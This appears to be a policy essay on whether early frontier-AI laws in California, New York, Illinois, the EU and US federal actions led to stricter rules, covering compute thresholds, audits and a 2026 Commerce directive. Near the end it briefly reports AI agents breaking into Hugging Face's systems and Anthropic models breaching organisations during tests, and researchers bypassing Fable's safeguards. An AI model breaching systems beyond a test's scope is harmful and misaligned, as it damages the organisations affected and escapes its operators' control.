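The laws and bills differ in whom they cover and in how easily that coverage can change. SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both changed a good deal between drafts.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Secretary of Commerce |
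| SB 1047, draft of May 2024 | Models above 10^26, or with performance similar to that of a model trained above 10^26 in 2024 | Regulators' reading of "similar" could change coverage |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 that cost over $100 million; covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 for over $10 million | A state agency, yearly, with a board's approval |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Models above 10^25, by presumption; others the Commission designates | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
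| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26, with heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Legislature |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers that have spent over $100 million training models above 10^26 | Legislature |
| RAISE Act, as later amended | Developers of models above 10^26 with yearly revenue over $500 million | Legislature |

Biden's order gave one official the most freedom. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and set a threshold of 10^26 operations until then. Its lower threshold for biological models shows that a government may set different thresholds for different fields, as Ball feared California's Frontier Model Division would. But the order applied the lower threshold only to models that might help someone design a pathogen, which is very different from singling out schools or law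 firms.

In Europe, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. This is much quicker than passing a new regulation. Article 51 says the Commission should respond to developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the article sets no formula for doing so. The paper also cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it regularly. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, that would have reduced the number of developers covered from twelve to perhaps two or three.

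The EU's threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The executive order's default of 10^26 was also unchanged when President Trump revoked the order. These were the two rules in force that let officials revise the number themselves, and officials neither lowered nor raised it under either one. That they didn't raise it matters more in Europe, where the Commission could have done so to keep wealthy newcomers and young companies out of the rule.

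SB 53 leaves out the power that a16z had attacked. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a bill to change them. Legislators also added the revenue test for the heavier duties. But SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 would have in one respect, because a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations has some reporting duties regardless of the model's cost or the developer's revenue. Without SB 1047's $100 million floor, these duties are the part of the law that cheaper computing will extend to smaller firms. On the assumptions above, the firm with a constant $10 million budget would reach the threshold in about five years.

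Some advocates want much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring above 10^22, a thousandth of the EU's figure. About 50 Nvidia A100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in a week, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of what one chip can do. Two other proposals would prohibit training only above 10^27, a thousand times the strictest proposal's limit. All of these proposals would need governments to sign an agreement, and no lawmaker has yet used an existing threshold as a step towards them.

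### What counts towards the number

Officials can also widen a rule by counting more kinds of computation toward the same threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because research on scaling laws measures the compute used in that run and because other firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model. The EU chose a broader approach in a recital to the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, which adds up the compute for the main run, fine-tuning and making synthetic training data.

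The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 then narrowed the effect on firms that modify other companies' models. Such a firm becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. SB 1047's figure for fine-tuning was similar, at 30 per cent of its main threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the United States to start counting at 15 per cent. In 2024 Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the original compute, and that the largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. On those figures, a rule starting at a third would have caught almost nobody, while one starting at 15 per cent would have come close to the most compute-heavy cases.

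Developers can estimate their own training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, uses the EU method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. The larger model's total is about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 as a sign that a model which generates language is general-purpose, so a model of this size can fall under the Act's basic documentation duties while remaining far below the threshold for the heavier ones. If the developer's training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, its models would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two years.

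The regulator has to take these totals largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the compute a developer reports or to discover undisclosed runs. Opponents predicted that people would evade a compute limit and that this would lead to surveillance. The demand for surveillance would arise from this inability to check, which regulators have so far accepted.

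### Why lawmakers might leave compute behind

These thresholds rely on a link between compute and capability that several developments weaken. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). V3 still scored within about ten points of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on a general index of quality. V3 would have fallen below the EU's compute threshold for presuming systemic risk.

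A developer can also use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one to get much of its ability with less compute. Or it can use more compute when the model is running, by having it reason at length or try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* gives an illustration in which a capability that needs 10^26 operations of training when a model answers immediately needs only 10^24 when it works much longer on each answer. The EU threshold does not count compute used at run time, and neither did Biden's order. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford legal scholar quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, thinks a compute threshold encourages companies to get below the line "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

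People who want the rules to keep up with these changes propose counting more toward the thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators take account of heavy computing at run time and adjust for computing savings of up to about tenfold in models built by reusing others. Under the second adjustment, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as 10^25, which would in effect lower the EU threshold tenfold for its developer without changing the number in Article 51. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 already treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This had limited effect on small firms because the act applied only to developers that had also spent over $100 million on frontier training.

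Run-time compute is harder to include in a threshold than training compute. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, but the compute a model uses after release depends on its customers, who can change it from one question to the next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "determination time". A state can't sensibly impose duties on how a developer trains a model if neither can know until after release that the rule applies.

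After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating AI. Their report sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (its staff or revenue), the cost of the model (including compute), what the model can do, or how many people use it. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute only as a first screen. They also recommend that lawmakers provide ways to update the number and to replace the measure itself.

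A revenue floor is easy to check because companies keep accounts, and cheaper chips alone don't push more firms over it. But revenue measures a company's size, which is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are. Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic tests of company size because DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build an influential model, while such a test might catch a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 requires both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue for its heavier duties, which spares large firms that only experiment with AI but also exempts developers with a powerful model and little revenue.

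A capability trigger would catch that developer, whatever its size. For example, a law might apply to any model that passes a specified test of finding software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues thought such triggers were promising for safety rules but saw practical difficulties. Someone has to decide which tests to trust, and companies will dispute results that bring them under the rule. They suggested that the tests run by the American and British government institutes, along with the companies' own safety frameworks, could form the basis for common standards.

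Whether a new test widens the rule depends on how the law combines it with the old one. SB 53 added a revenue test that developers must meet as well as the compute test, so fewer developers have the heavier duties. Under the EU Act, a model can qualify without meeting the compute test. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 based on its capabilities, data, energy use or reach, and 10,000 registered business users in Europe can count as a sign of reach. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to models that fall outside the numerical thresholds. Conversely, a company above 10^25 may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The EU Act has therefore allowed the Commission to reach smaller developers from the beginning, without lowering the threshold.

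### The governor's objection and wider rules

Besides warning about small models, Newsom asked more broadly in his veto message whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and size or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". DeepSeek's V3 appeared three months later. Nobody has shown that it was dangerous in the way he meant, but it supported his point that training compute can be a poor guide to ability.

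A legislature that followed this reasoning would have to screen small models too, to find out which ones are dangerous. In spring 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, compared with about 30 above 10^25. Even with a cutoff at 10^23, regulators would therefore have had to screen about ten times as many models as under the EU's rule. Most of the added models would be cheaper ones from the start-ups and universities that SB 1047 was designed to exempt.

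Opponents of SB 1047 who prefer rules on uses to rules on models can accept Newsom's argument without wanting the state to screen small models, though rules on uses would also reach small firms. For those who object to the threshold itself, it is hard to argue both that it will fall to cover small developers and that it wrongly ignores them. Anyone who makes both complaints has to say which is the problem.

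Newsom's objection that SB 1047 was too narrow helped to defeat the bill but did not lead to a wider law. California kept the 10^26 figure in SB 53 and moved the heavier duties towards richer companies.

### How well the mechanisms fit

In a cost-lowering slope, the first rule makes later ones easier to adopt, so lawmakers would tend to reuse parts of it. There is some sign of this in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which all use the 10^26 compute threshold from Biden's order. But legislators didn't lower the threshold, and they added spending or revenue tests that the order lacked. The order seems to have made it easier to keep the same threshold, which more models exceed each year. No known model exceeded it when Biden signed the order.

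The Commission is a better test of the opponents' fear, because it has been able to lower its compute threshold easily since 2024. It has not done so, but two years is a short time. Advice from supporters of regulation suggests that the obligations on companies already covered are more likely to change than the threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that governments begin with general principles, build up their regulators' expertise quickly and move towards specific rules later. That plan uses the early law to make the later one easier to write, but the later law would make the rules more detailed without necessarily covering more developers.

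Small changes are a more serious worry here, because coverage depends on technical choices that few voters will hear about. Setting the fine-tuning cutoff at 15 per cent rather than a third, or giving reused models a tenfold allowance, could decide whether hundreds of firms fall under a law. So far, the EU has widened coverage by counting more kinds of compute than Heim and Koessler advised, then narrowed it by exempting nearly everyone who makes minor modifications. Opponents worried about this slope would do better to watch the guidelines than the compute threshold itself.

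An administration-cost slope begins when a rule becomes too much work to administer. Kumar and Manning's median estimates imply that the EU's threshold would cover about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. They think governments will have to hire more staff, lighten the duties on less risky models or exempt some models. Epoch AI likewise concluded that a regulator must handle the larger number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising the threshold is the easiest option for overworked officials, and it would narrow the rule. Ball expected regulators to look for more to do, which implies that they would keep the threshold where it is and ask for a bigger budget. Whether the Commission raises the threshold or keeps it will be better evidence about his forecast than anything in the first two years. In California, the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on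 SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027.

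## Did the first state and European laws lead to stricter ones?

A law can require more of every company above its threshold without changing the threshold. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois enacted similar laws in 2026, and that September Newsom signed two more about the people who audit AI systems. If SB 1047's opponents were right about the slippery slope, each law should have required more than the one before it, but only some did.

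### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have dictated some safeguards and forbidden any release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer instead writes its own safety framework, describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects unreleased model weights. It must publish the framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't forbid any release or require an outside audit of whether the developer follows its framework. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

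The fines also shrank. A first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer 10 per cent of its spending on training compute, or $10 million for a $100 million model. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, but a developer can be fined for a missing report or a broken promise, whereas SB 1047's fines required actual harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A smaller firm whose model passes 10^26 operations must publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it faces no such fine if it doesn't.

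California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An opponent could fairly quote this as a plan to go further. But the same findings also include the aim of sparing smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

### New York moved towards California

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as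 quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the 2025 text. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's summary, New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. California's milder law, already in force, seems to have led New York to weaken a stricter bill. Slippery-slope arguments rarely allow for that possibility, though the same mechanism can explain it, since a ready-made text is easier to adopt whether the alternative is stricter or looser.

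New York still went further than California. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (both states require faster notice if lives are in danger). The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" and that developers must pay a share of its costs, which earlier versions of the bill did not require. Large developers also may not operate in New York without filing a statement of their ownership and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*.

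This office resembles the Frontier Model Division more than anything California enacted does. It has its own staff, can write rules, and is funded by the companies it oversees. Like the Division, it has no authority to approve or refuse a model.

### Illinois brought back the audit

Illinois's SB 315 restored the yearly outside audit that California and New York had both dropped. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to check whether they have complied with the act's safety and transparency duties. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips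 the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million. A bad report doesn't stop a release, whereas a refused certificate would have under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047.

Illinois also has a filing requirement that is worded like licensing. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, plus anything else the state's emergency management agency asks for on the form. The act gives the agency no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A developer that never files owes up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The requirement is therefore registration, and turning it into licensing would take another act of the legislature.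 That act could be short because the list of companies and the ban on operating without a filing would already exist.

The table compares the three state laws with SB 1047. Each verdict compares a law with the one to its left.

| Demand | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None (milder) | None (same) | None (same) |
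| Safety plan | Includes set safeguards, such as the ability to shut down | Developer writes and must follow its own (milder) | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | Every year | None (milder) | None (same) | Every year from 2028 (stricter) |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days (milder) | Within 72 hours (stricter) | Within 72 hours (same) |
| Registration | None | None (same) | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs (stricter) | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs (slightly stricter) |
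| Highest fine for breaking safety duties | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million (milder) | $1 million, then $3 million (stricter) | $1 million, then $3 million (same) |
| Regulator's power to add duties | Yearly audit rules and guidance | No general power (milder) | Further reporting and publication duties (stricter) | No general power (milder) |

Liability barely changed across the three enacted laws. None gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue its developer, and only the attorney general can seek the large fines. People can still bring ordinary lawsuits, such as for negligence.

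The laws in the table became stricter on audits, deadlines, registration and fines within a year of SB 53. This gives opponents some support, but the later laws are still far from the outcome they fear, since a developer can release a model in all three states without anyone's approval. Measured from SB 1047 instead, the laws became much milder and then regained some of that strictness, but SB 1047 never became law and so could not be the first step on a slippery slope.

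### The same text with one clause added

Illinois's legislators worked from the text of California's SB 53. The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and its main section follows SB 53's order clause by clause, covering the framework, the yearly review, the transparency report, the summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and the ban on false statements. The one large difference is an audit requirement, which comes between the transparency report and the risk summaries. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the act as modelled on California's and New York's.

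This is the reuse of machinery that the third of the five questions is about, and it fits a cost-lowering slope. Because the definitions had been settled elsewhere, Illinois's legislators only had to argue about what to add. They also moved quickly. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill was filed in January 2025 as a business bill and lay idle for over a year. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments to it on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0 under its short-debate procedure.

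A lopsided vote could mean that earlier laws had made the subject seem routine, which would be a small-change or attitude-altering slope. It could also mean that the bill was mild enough for nearly everyone to support. Its sponsors were Republican leaders in both chambers, who don't usually want licensing. The law firm Cooley (2026) thought the act might represent "the next phase of AI regulation", a move from disclosure to outside verification. So far, one state has made that move.

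### California regulated the auditors

The two laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 place no new duties on AI developers. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, directs the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one to develop or release a model. In a lawsuit over harm, a court may consider an audit that met the standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability.

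An earlier, stronger version of SB 813 included a state AI standards and safety commission, which California Assembly staff said would have published minimum compliance standards and a more demanding set above them. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill in January by 31 votes to 7, with the commission still in it. The version without the commission won its final Senate vote 37 to 0. Opposition fell as the bill got weaker, as you would expect from ordinary bargaining.

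AB 1405 imposes stricter rules, but on auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with a state agency, which can remove auditors for misconduct. An earlier draft would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only forbids them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

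California thus built a register of auditors after its legislators had removed the audit requirement from SB 53. A later bill might need only a sentence or two to make large developers hire a registered auditor, because it wouldn't have to define who is qualified. Of all the steps in the sequence, this one most concretely makes a stricter law easier to adopt. If California requires audits of frontier developers by about 2030 and uses the register to do it, the 2026 laws will have helped bring about a stricter one. If developers and insurers start using the auditors voluntarily and legislators don't require audits, the register will have been a substitute for a mandate.

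### Europe postponed some duties and enforced others

The EU began with a stricter law than any American state has passed. Its AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

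The Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026, as the original Act had scheduled. This made life harder for developers, but it was a direct effect of the Act rather than a further step down a slope, so objecting to it in 2024 was not a slippery-slope argument.

The next European AI law mostly loosened the first. The Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in medical devices, were due to apply in two stages, on 2 August 2026 and a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. In 2025, the Commission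 had already withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm done by AI.

The delay fits Volokh's administration-cost mechanism. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk duties were late, so the duties were hard to apply, and legislators loosened them. But Europe loosened its rules mostly for makers of high-risk products, while the largest model developers became subject to enforcement on schedule. The new bans concern particular harmful outputs, as did the deepfake ban that Ng would have welcomed.

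### Who gained a stake in more rules

In Ball's version of the political-power slope, the regulator pushes for wider powers. That can't have happened through official reports so far, because no state regulator had reported on these laws before legislators wrote the stricter ones. Under SB 53, California's emergency office and its Department of Technology owe their first yearly reports by 1 January 2027. New York's new office enforces an act that takes effect on the same day, and Illinois's agency must deliver its first report, with any "recommended updates to this Act", by January 2029. Ball's forecast can first be properly tested from 2027, when these offices start telling legislators what they think the law lacks.

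Auditors have a clearer interest. Illinois law guarantees them paying customers, and California law protects registered auditors from unregistered competitors. California also exempted licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules, which suggests that their profession was already following the legislation. The market is tiny for now. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had only two developers above the 10^26 threshold, and even several times as many would support only a small industry. The big accounting firms could lobby effectively for wider mandates, but they were able to do that before anyone regulated AI.

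SB 813 gives safety researchers more modest influence. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and it must report their findings to the legislature. Both the companies and people who want stronger standards will have a formal way to make their case.

Some of the largest developers changed sides. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in December 2025 it joined Anthropic in speaking favourably of New York's act, while asking for a federal law. SB 53's own findings offer a better explanation than the theory that large companies want rules to hurt smaller rivals, which fits poorly with laws whose heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. According to the findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them adds little burden for those companies and binds competitors that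 don't publish them. The companies changed their position because the laws became milder. Their support is therefore better evidence of how mild these laws are than of new power to get harsher ones, at least until a company supports a rule that would burden it. Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases is the nearest example.

### The campaign to stop state laws

Opponents organised too, and put much of their effort into federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as the law firm Alston & Bird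 noted.

Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include a16z and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

If political momentum makes laws stricter because legislators fear a lobby less after it loses, states should have become bolder after the 99 to 1 vote in July 2025. Instead, over the following nine months, California enacted a transparency law with no audit requirement and New York cut its penalties by 90%. The vote may have been a poor signal of the lobby's strength, because even senators who wanted a federal standard could dislike a ten-year ban that didn't include one. Or perhaps the industry's influence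 on governors mattered more than its influence on Congress. Illinois acted in May 2026, after two other states had shown that such a law could survive, and its near-unanimous votes are consistent with momentum. But California and New York count against momentum as the main cause.

Federal law could still end this sequence. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and Illinois let developers comply through a federal rule that is at least as strict. For Illinois, that rule must also require independent audits, so a mild federal reporting law would leave the state's audits in place unless Congress expressly overrode them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that, after the midterm elections, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill to preempt only less stringent state laws, which would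 leave states free to pass stricter ones.

### Incidents and elections

Events in 2026 could have led to stricter laws even without the earlier ones. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

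None of this can explain Illinois's audits, because the legislature passed SB 315 in May and Senate Republicans described it as law by 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Edly-Allen said the aim was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Fears about computer security that Claude Mythos Preview had raised that spring may have played a part.

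The incidents are a more plausible cause of California's auditor laws. LegiScan's *CA AB1405* (2025) shows that a committee held the bill in August 2025, and the page still listed no later action at the end of July 2026. Newsom signed the bill six weeks later. Announcing the signing of SB 813, McNerney mentioned that week's news that powerful AI systems working with agents posed "real threats to humanity" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying that the technology demanded "sustained action from every level of government". But California's two-year session ended on 31 August, so any surviving bill had to pass that month anyway. McNerney also credited the panel of academics, which had recommended outside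 evaluation a year before the incidents.

Supporters of SB 1047 had warned that an accident would produce a panicked law, but after the first serious incidents California passed weakened versions of two bills that had existed since 2025. Supporters can answer that the state stayed calm because it already had a transparency law, as the reverse slope predicts. Opponents can answer that it stayed calm because nobody died. One state's response over one summer isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

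The November midterms came too late to cause any of these laws, but they will make it harder to tell what caused the next ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress, took six governorships from Republicans and gained full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. If legislators pass much stricter laws in 2027, the election will be the simplest explanation, and anyone who credits SB 53 will have to show that it had an effect beyond the election's.

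### Would audits have come without SB 53?

The idea of auditing frontier developers is older than any of the laws that passed. SB 1047 included an audit requirement in 2024. In June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues noted that bills under discussion in Illinois and New York already included yearly third-party audits. Illinois legislators therefore didn't need SB 53 to think of audits or to want them. SB 53 probably gave them agreed wording and the example of a large state whose AI companies had accepted it. This may have affected when the Illinois bill passed and by how much more than whether anyone proposed it. Neither state's audit bill had become law before SB 53 did, and afterward Illinois ended up with required audits while New York did not.

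Three enacted laws are too few to show how often this happens, and they are not independent, since each legislature read the others' work. It would help to compare states that have a frontier-AI law with similar states that don't, and the election has created a possible comparison group in the states where Democrats have just taken full control. Those states face the same incidents and voter concerns as California, New York and Illinois but have no office, definitions or auditors in place. If a first law makes stricter ones more likely, California, New York and Illinois should move towards approval powers sooner. If the other states go straight to strict laws, the first step made little difference.

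## Did reporting rules lead to government approval of models in the United States?

California, New York and Illinois all left the decision to release a model with its developer. The federal government had no law on frontier models, and in 2025 the Trump administration had removed the rules it inherited. Yet on 30 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" one of its models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Opponents of compute thresholds had warned since 2023 that reporting would turn into asking permission. The approval Lutnick announced was close to what they had warned about, but it came about in a way they had not described.

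### Two threshold rules, both withdrawn

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. In January 2025, in its last days, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

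These two steps fit the opponents' forecast well. In less than fifteen months, the government reused a reporting rule's compute threshold in a licensing rule, as you would expect if the first rule made the second easier to adopt. But developers needed a licence only to send weights abroad, so a developer that kept them on American servers could release the model without government approval.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that administration officials called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome. Within four months, in May, the Commerce Department also rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation" (*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review blog). After that, no federal rule required a developer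 to report or seek a licence because of a model's training compute.

Voluntary testing continued after the reporting duty ended. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes agreements in which major developers let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. According to Anthropic, its testing work with the government had been going on for nearly two years by June 2026, so it began while the reporting duty was still in force.

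### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to build classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models". The order therefore uses a capability trigger and doesn't mention training compute.

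The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer could also work with officials to choose which partners would get the model early. The section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

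The order became less strict for developers as it was drafted. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", which Gary Marcus had asked the Senate for in 2023. A draft in May then ruled out licensing, in the same words as the final order, but allowed 90 days for the government's review. The final order cut this to 30 days.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed out how much institutional machinery it built, as an opponent of licensing would. The order supplies a legal category of model, a test for belonging to it, a review period and a procedure for choosing early customers. A later president or Congress could turn this into licensing mostly by making participation compulsory and letting officials refuse approval. PPC Land (2026) saw the order as close in structure to the requirement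 that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. But Biden's requirement was mandatory and used compute to determine which models it covered, while the new order was optional and used tests of cyber ability.

### Anthropic's models switched off

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

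The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarised the government's position from the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the method could help someone make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that applying this standard for withdrawal to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

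Commerce issued the directive as a letter telling one company that it needed a licence for certain exports, under a power Congress gave it in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That power is unrelated to reporting or compute. According to the legal site Just Security, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to firms exporting semiconductors to China, but Rozenshtein says it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

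The letter stretched the law. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, which relied on a copy published by Bloomberg, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It is also unclear whether typing a question to a model and reading the answer counts as receiving an export. Under the regulations, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a user of Fable never sees its weights or code, and Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it. On 23 June a legal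 technology company challenged the directive in court.

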